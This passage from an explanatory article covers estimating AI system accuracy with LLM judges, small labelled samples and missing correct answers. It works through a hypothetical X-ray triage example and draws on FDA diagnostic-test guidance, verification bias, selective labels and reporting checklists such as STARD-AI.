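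Later work finds even smaller savings when a tester compares two systems. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studied judges of AI agents on three benchmarks. On two of them, a judge added about half as much precision to the estimated difference between two agents as to one agent's score, and on the third it added even less. If a judge made 400 labels worth 500 for a single score, they would be worth about 450 for a comparison. Only tasks on which one agent succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison, and on one benchmark the judges were worse at telling success from failure on those tasks.

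Testers might hope to label cases once and reuse the judge's error rates for each new version. The *Rogan–Gladen* correction makes this possible in principle:

accuracy = (pass rate − *w*)/(*r* − *w*)

Here *r* is the share of right outputs that the judge passes, and *w* is the share of wrong outputs that it passes. For Judge B they are 99% and 75%, which gives 0.22/0.24, or about 92%, rather than 95%. Because the formula divides by 0.24, an error of one point in the pass rate changes the result by about four points. The estimate of *w* also comes from only 16 wrong outputs. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that correcting with rates from an old version made the error larger in 59 of 60 comparisons on one benchmark. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the accuracy and the judge's two rates together, within set bounds, and can let the rates differ between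 groups of cases. This makes better use of the data, but a new version still needs new labels.

When the labelled sample is very small, prediction-powered inference can also do worse than the labels alone. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) found this for several forms of the method when estimating how one model's accuracy varied across kinds of question, using 50, 100 or 200 labels. One form had about twice the average squared error of the labels alone at all three sample sizes. The paper's own method, LACE, did as well as more than five times as many labels would have done alone. This gain is consistent with the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved, which concerns estimates of a single overall accuracy.

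### Choosing which cases to label

A tester can get more from the same number of labels by choosing more cases where the judge is unreliable. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a study in two stages. The judge first rates every case, and people then rate a sample, with more of their ratings going to kinds of cases where the judge predicts them poorly. Such a sample is still random within each group, but each correction needs a weight:

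(1/*M*) Σ *j<sub>i</sub>* + (1/*M*) Σ (*s<sub>i</sub>* − *j<sub>i</sub>*)/π<sub>*i*</sub>

The first sum now covers all *M* cases, the second covers the labelled ones, and π<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the tester chose case *i* for labelling.

Suppose 2,000 of the clinic's 10,000 X-rays come from a portable scanner, and the judge disagrees with the labels on 16% of those but on only 1% of the rest. With 400 labels drawn at random from all the X-rays, the standard error is about 1.0 point. With 200 labels from each group, it is about 0.8 points, which random sampling would need about 625 labels to match. Each labelled portable X-ray stands for 10 cases, and each labelled X-ray from the rest stands for 40. If the judge overestimated accuracy by 10 points on portable X-rays and was right on average on the rest, a tester who ignored these weights would make a correction of 5 points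 instead of 2.

The gain depends on knowing in advance where the judge is weak, but a wrong guess only makes the estimate less precise, as long as every case has some chance of selection and the tester records that chance. Very small chances are risky because a single error can then dominate the estimate, as happened with some methods for finding failures. Dorner and colleagues also tried sampling within groups and found that, for the best models, adding a judge rarely more than doubled the value of the labels compared with the same sampling without a judge.

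Testers may also want to use the labels they already have to choose which case to label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered inference assumes the choice of cases does not depend on earlier results, and cites newer methods that drop this assumption. With these methods, a tester who finds several errors among portable X-rays can make such cases more likely to be selected, as long as the new selection probability is set before anyone sees the next label. The usual margin of error is not valid if the tester stops as soon as the estimate looks good.

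## How should cases without a correct answer be reported?

Even a tester who chooses carefully which cases to label will end up with some that have no correct answer. The tester can drop these cases, estimate their answers or report a range of possible results, and the choice can change the result by several percentage points. The best choice depends largely on why the answers are missing.

### Why an answer is missing

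Some answers are not yet known. If a hospital defines "urgent" by what happens to a patient over the next month, last week's X-rays have no labels yet. The developer can report the date when the labels will be ready and publish an updated result then.

Other correct answers are impractical to obtain for every case. Giving every patient a CT scan, for example, would be expensive and would expose healthy people to radiation. The developer may still be able to pay for scans of a random sample of patients.

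In a third group of cases, experts disagree about the answer, such as whether a certain amount of fluid around a lung is urgent. For these cases, the developer can report how the experts were divided.

Finally, a decision may prevent anyone from observing the answer. If a doctor drains a lung immediately, nobody finds out whether the patient could safely have waited four hours.

The cases without answers are rarely typical. If they are mostly blurred X-rays, the labelled X-rays are easier than average, and dropping the unlabelled ones makes the system look better than it is. If the labels come from CT scans that a hospital orders only for puzzling X-rays, the labelled X-rays are harder than average, and the system looks worse than it is.

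### Best and worst cases

The triage system was right on 432 of the 450 disclosed X-rays with a confirmed answer, so dropping the other 50 gives an accuracy of 96%. Its accuracy on all 500 could be anywhere from 86.4% (432/500), if it was wrong on all 50, to 96.4% (482/500), if it was right on all 50.

In general, if the system is right on a share *a* of the labelled cases and a share *m* of all cases has no label, its accuracy lies between

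*a*(1 − *m*) and *a*(1 − *m*) + *m*

The range is always *m* wide, here 10 percentage points. The 96% is near the top of the range, so dropping the 50 cases can understate the accuracy by at most 0.4 points but overstate it by as much as 9.6.

The range can be much wider for the share of urgent cases that the system detects. Suppose 60 of the 450 labelled X-rays were urgent and the system detected 54 of them, or 90%. Of the 50 unlabelled X-rays, it marked 20 as urgent and 30 as routine. If it was wrong on all 50, the 30 it marked as routine were urgent, so it detected 54 of 90 urgent cases, or 60%. If it was right on all 50, the 20 it marked as urgent were urgent, so it detected 74 of 80, or 92.5%.

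These ranges describe only the 500 X-rays. If the 500 are a random sample, sampling error adds further uncertainty. In the worst case, the system made 68 errors, and the exact binomial method supports a claim of only about 84% accuracy, compared with 94.1% for the 450 labelled cases alone.

The range for the difference between two systems' accuracies can be much narrower than the range for either accuracy. Suppose a second system is right on 427 of the 450 labelled X-rays and gives the same output as the first system on 46 of the 50 unlabelled ones. Its accuracy is between 85.4% and 95.4%, a range that overlaps almost completely with the first system's. But on those 46 X-rays the two systems are either both right or both wrong, so only the other four unlabelled X-rays can affect the difference between them. The first system is ahead by at least 0.2 percentage points and at most 1.8.

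Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, calculates such bounds exactly and shows that they are less helpful for measures that take confidence into account. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labelling the cases on which the classifiers disagreed was always enough to find the most accurate one, but never enough for a measure that penalises confident errors more heavily. Even with hindsight about which labels to collect, settling those comparisons took 56% to 57% of the labels on average.

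### Evidence for a narrower range

The best evidence is a random sample of the missing answers. Suppose all 50 X-rays lack an answer only because nobody paid for a CT scan. The developer picks 20 of them at random, pays for a closer examination of those patients' records and scans, and finds that the system was right on 17. With 95% confidence, it was right on between 34 and 47 of the 50. Its accuracy on all 500 is therefore between 93.2% and 95.8%, which is below the original 96%. The 20 labels have narrowed the range from 10 points to less than 3.

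A documented cause for the missing answers can also help. If a disk failure destroyed the records for one week in March, the lost answers probably have nothing to do with how hard the X-rays were. The developer can check this by comparing that week's X-rays with the others on everything the hospital recorded, such as patient age, scanner and image quality.

Evidence about individual cases may also rule out the extremes. For example, Epoch AI observed that other runs had already solved most of the programming tasks it left out. The system's own confidence is much weaker evidence.

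### When checks depend on the system's output

Sometimes the system's output determines which cases get an answer. Suppose a tax office uses an AI system to flag returns that may contain errors. The office audits all 100 flagged returns and a random sample of 90 from the other 900.

| | Returns | Audited | Errors found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 3 | 30 |

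The audits found 83 faulty returns, 80 of which the system had flagged. Each audited return in the second row represents ten unflagged returns, so the 3 faulty ones there imply about 30 among all 900. The system therefore catches about 80 of 110 faulty returns, or 73%. Dividing 80 by 83 would give 96%, which is too high because it leaves out the faulty returns that were neither flagged nor audited.

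This distortion, called *verification bias*, makes the system look worse at clearing correct returns. Of the 107 audited returns without an error, the system had left 87 unflagged, or 81%. After weighting, the figure is 870 of 890, or 98%.

The corrected 73% is imprecise because it depends on only three faulty returns. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 49% to 92%. Auditing more unflagged returns would narrow this range. If the auditors had picked 90 suspicious returns instead of random ones, multiplying by ten would probably have overestimated the number of errors.

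If the office had audited only flagged returns, the naive figure would have been 100%, no matter how many cases the system missed. Some medical studies have nearly the same problem. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, calls verification bias their main limitation. Doctors can't biopsy healthy women at random, but researchers can check a cancer registry for later diagnoses. Only seven of the studies did this for women who screened negative. The other six reported only cancers found at screening.

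### Answers hidden by earlier decisions

A person's decision can hide answers in the same way. A bank finds out whether applicants repay a loan only if it lends to them. Researchers use the term *selective labels* when past decisions determine which cases have an answer.

If the bank recorded everything that influenced its decisions, an analyst could estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans by looking at accepted applicants with the same records. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that this method fails if the decision also depended on something unrecorded that is related to the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a judge, who may know things about a defendant that are not in the data. Two defendants with identical records may then differ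 in whatever led the judge to release one and detain the other.

Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. If one loan officer accepts more applicants than another, the first officer's records contain outcomes for people the second would have rejected. This works only if the officers receive similar applicants, and it can't help with the kinds of applicants that every officer rejects. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that nobody can assess the accuracy of either people or machines in such cases.

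*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to predict which patients will recover consciousness after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of 2,497 patients, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered, mostly because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or because another condition, such as organ failure, had intervened. Some earlier studies counted all such patients as not recovering. A model trained on those labels largely learns when doctors tend to stop treatment. If doctors then follow the model's predictions, patients who might have recovered will die, and their deaths will seem to confirm the predictions.

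For each patient, Shen and colleagues instead used three to five experts' estimates of how likely recovery would have been with continued treatment. They measured accuracy on the patients with known outcomes and, for the rest, measured agreement with the experts separately, without treating the estimates as correct answers. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could give quite different probabilities for the others. With the researchers' own model, closer agreement with the experts generally meant lower accuracy on known outcomes, a trade-off that a single combined score would have hidden.

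### The FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests

Medical regulators faced these problems long before AI systems were common. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) is still on the US agency's website. It is not legally binding. It recommends a choice of comparison in four steps:

1. If a reference standard is available, use it, and report sensitivity and *specificity*, the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears.
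2. If using it on everyone is impractical, use it on some patients and correct the results for verification bias.
3. If there is no reference standard, find out whether experts can construct one. They should do this without looking at the new test's results, and ideally before the study starts.
4. If they can't, report agreement with another method, and do not call it accuracy.

For the last step, the FDA recommends two figures. *Positive percent agreement* is the share of the comparison method's positive results that are also positive on the new test, and *negative percent agreement* is the equivalent for negative results. A single figure for overall agreement can mislead. In one of the FDA's examples, two tests each agree with the comparison method on 96.5% of 572 people, but one matches only 67.8% of the positive results while the other matches 97.6%.

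Agreement also depends on how common the condition is. In another example, positive agreement is 90.9% in a group where 23% of people have the condition. Quadrupling the number of people without it lowers the figure to 76.8%, although neither test has changed. A developer therefore can't assume that an agreement figure from an emergency department will hold in a screening clinic.

The FDA wants researchers to report how many people they planned to test, how many they tested, how many they included in the analysis and how many they left out. It also recommends giving fractions along with percentages, such as 490/500 (98%), so that readers can see the denominator.

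Discarding a test's unclear results would probably bias the figures. One option the FDA mentions is to calculate the figures twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. This advice concerns unclear outputs from the test. The range from 86.4% to 96.4% applies the same idea to the 50 X-rays, which have clear outputs but no known answer.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

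When a new test disagrees with an imperfect comparison method, researchers may recheck only the cases in disagreement with a better method and revise the original table. The FDA objects to this practice, which it calls *discrepant resolution*. In its example, a new test and an older one disagree on nine of 220 people. The reference standard agrees with the new test on eight of the nine, and the researchers revise the table to match. The example also gives the true condition of all 220 people, so the revised figures can be checked against it.

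| New test compared with | Overall match | Share of positives found |
|---|---|---|
| Older test | 95.9% | 90.9% |
| Older test, corrected where the two disagreed | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Reference standard for everyone | 96.4% | 86.3% |

The correction makes the estimate worse because nobody rechecked the seven wrong results on which the two tests agreed, including six where both missed the condition. Such a correction can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the overall agreement can only rise. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise it.

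AI developers make the same mistake if they correct an answer key by reviewing only the cases where their system disagreed with the key. Every label they overturn raises the score, while wrong labels that the system matched stay in place. To get an unbiased estimate, developers can review all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then weight the sample as in the tax example.

### Reporting checklists

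Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended a widely used medical checklist to AI. More than 240 people took part in the process, according to Sounderajah and colleagues, and the result adds or changes 18 items. Several items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* bear on missing answers. Researchers should report:

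- who labelled the data, how, and with what experience
- what the reference standard was and why they chose it
- whether the people applying it could see the system's outputs
- how they handled unclear results and missing data, for both the system and the reference standard
- how many participants remained at each stage, in a diagram
- a table of the system's results against the reference standard

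STARD-AI is recent, so the evidence on compliance comes from a similar checklist for medical imaging, CLAIM. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combined earlier reviews of 421 studies. The median study reported 68% of the applicable items. At least half of the studies did not report how they handled missing data, and at least half did not show how many cases they included and excluded. Compliance was somewhat higher after CLAIM appeared in 2020 but did not rise significantly in the following years. Over the whole period, later studies were less likely to explain their choice of reference standard.

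*A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* found that its 34 imaging studies reported 71% of checklist items on average, but only seven (21%) reported how they had handled missing data. Studies can therefore score well overall while omitting the item that matters most for cases without a correct answer.

### Complete reporting and valid labels

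A study can report everything on the checklist and still have poor labels. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI systems that search dental images for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 studies, the label was a person's reading of the same image the system received, and in one more, the source of the label could not be determined. The 44 studies are not a representative sample of the field.

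A dentist's reading is a weak standard for this disease. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray showed only 27% of the lesions that researchers confirmed under a microscope, while a three-dimensional scan showed 89%. A system and a dentist given the same X-ray will both miss a lesion that isn't visible on it. Hiding the system's output from the dentist does not prevent these shared errors, because they come from the image.

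Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate what a reported figure would mean if a system simply reproduced a dentist's labels:

share of real lesions found = *s* × *h* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *h*)

Here *s* is the share of the dentist's positive cases that the system finds, *h* is the share of real lesions that the dentist finds, and *c* is the system's specificity measured against the dentist. If *s* = 0.90, *h* = 0.27 and *c* = 0.98, the system finds 26% of real lesions. A paper could report a sensitivity of 90% for a system that misses about three-quarters of them. The 26% is hypothetical and can't be used to correct a reported sensitivity, because a real system may find lesions that dentists miss, or share even more of their errors.

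One commercial product found 92.3% of lesions when the standard was two people's reading of the same X-rays, but 47.9% in another study where the standard was three-dimensional scans. The studies also differed in size and patients, so the difference in standards may not explain the whole gap.

Alkhattab and Bokhary conclude that complete reporting and valid labels are separate matters. None of the checklists they examined, including STARD-AI, covers whether the label came from information the system did not have. They want to add this question to an existing item instead of creating another checklist. The change would take little effort and would have exposed the problem in most of their 44 studies.

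### Four ways to handle missing answers

Excluding cases is simple, and it is reasonable when the answers are missing for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a disk failure. It is also the obvious choice for a faulty exam question that has no answer, since no system can answer it correctly. But researchers often exclude cases by default. According to *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test*, diagnostic studies often include only complete cases, although the STARD guidelines recommend assessing the effect of missing data or estimating the missing values.

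Bounding requires no assumption about the missing answers, which makes it hard for a developer to manipulate and easy for a hospital to check. It works well when few answers are missing. If five of the 500 X-rays had no answer, the range would be one percentage point wide. It provides very little information when most are missing. A model that was right on 90% of the cardiac arrest patients with known outcomes could be right on anywhere from 38% to 96% of all 2,497.

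Modelling uses what the developer knows about the cases without answers. Suppose the system was right on 392 of 400 clear labelled X-rays (98%) and 40 of 50 blurred ones (80%), and that 40 of the 50 unlabelled X-rays are blurred. If it does as well on unlabelled X-rays as on labelled ones of the same kind, it was right on about 42 of the 50, for an overall accuracy of 94.8%. This estimate is more informative than a ten-point range and more plausible than the 96% measured on labelled X-rays alone.

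The developer can also get this figure by weighting. Only 50 of the 90 blurred X-rays have a label, so each labelled one counts 1.8 times. In more complicated cases, weighting and predicting the missing answers can give different results. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines them in a *doubly robust* estimate, which is designed to be right if either the predictions or the weights are right. It still assumes that the records include whatever determined which cases have labels. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) instead estimates an upper limit on how much selection can distort a model's measured error, but this also depends on identifying the factors behind the selection.

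The main objection to modelling is that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates. The FDA warns of this and recommends reporting results for several models. If the triage system were right on only 60% of blurred X-rays without an answer, its overall accuracy would be 93.2% instead of 94.8%. Prediction-powered inference avoids much of this guesswork when the developer can label a random sample.

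Of the four approaches, only reporting agreement with experts measures anything on cases whose answer nobody can ever know. For example, it can show that a system is far more pessimistic than every expert about patients whose doctors withdrew life support, which is worth knowing even if the experts may be wrong. But the developer should never include these cases in the accuracy figure.

Developers can combine these methods. They can always publish the full range, which takes one line and requires no assumptions, and add a narrower estimate with the evidence for it.

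### A model report

The table shows what the developer of the triage system might publish.

| What to report | Entry for the triage system |
|---|---|
| Selection | 500 X-rays that an outsider drew at random from the 10,000 in the test set |
| Accounting | 500 drawn, 500 run, 450 with a confirmed answer, 50 without, none replaced |
| Reference standard | CT scan and later records, assessed by a radiologist who saw neither the X-ray nor the system's output |
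| Reasons for missing answers | 15 not yet known, 20 too costly, 10 disputed, 5 hidden by early treatment |
| Accuracy on confirmed cases | 432/450 = 96.0% (95% confidence interval 93.8% to 97.5%) |
| Range for all cases | 432/500 to 482/500 = 86.4% to 96.4% |
| Urgent cases detected | 54/60 = 90.0% on confirmed cases; 60.0% to 92.5% on all cases |
| Estimate with assumptions | 94.8% if unlabelled X-rays are as hard as labelled ones of the same sharpness; 93.2% if the system is right on only 60% of the blurred ones |
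| Agreement, kept separate | Matched the majority of five radiologists on 7 of the 10 disputed X-rays |
| No output from the system | 0/500 |
| Next update | When the 15 outstanding answers arrive |

A hospital can use the reasons to see how much the range could still shrink. Fifteen answers will arrive without further effort and 20 more can be paid for. Together, these 35 answers would reduce the range from 10 points to 3. The last 15 cases are disputed and will stay uncertain unless the experts agree on a definition of "urgent" that settles them.

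### Open-ended outputs

The FDA's guidance covers only tests with two possible results. It is hard to apply to a language model that writes a full report on each X-ray, because one report may contain eight correct statements, one error and one claim that nobody can check.

The developer first has to decide what counts as a case. Suppose a model writes 100 reports of ten statements each, and 50 of the 1,000 statements cannot be checked. If each statement is a case, the range for accuracy is 5 percentage points wide. If each report is a case and counts as correct only when all its statements are, and the 50 statements are in 50 different reports that are otherwise correct, the range is 50 points wide. Both figures are legitimate, but a developer who could choose after seeing the results would have a reason to pick the narrower range.

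It is also harder to keep the reference standard independent of the output. A radiologist can decide whether an X-ray is urgent before the triage system runs, but can't prepare an answer to every claim a model might make in a report. If the radiologist instead checks each statement in the report, they will miss whatever the model left out. The tax office makes the same mistake when it audits only flagged returns. A list of findings from the CT scan, written before anyone sees the report, would reveal the omissions, but someone would still have to check any additional claims separately.

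Medical practice also offers only partial guidance on refusals. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI* tested a dental system on 59 patients and counted every "N/A" as a wrong classification, because a dentist can't act on it. The paper separately reported how often the system gave a definite answer. Counting refusals as errors makes sense when every patient has a correct classification. But when a language model receives an X-ray too blurred to interpret, declining to answer may be the best response, and counting that as an error rewards guessing. The developer could decide before the test which cases don't contain enough information for an answer, and report refusals on those separately from refusals on the rest.
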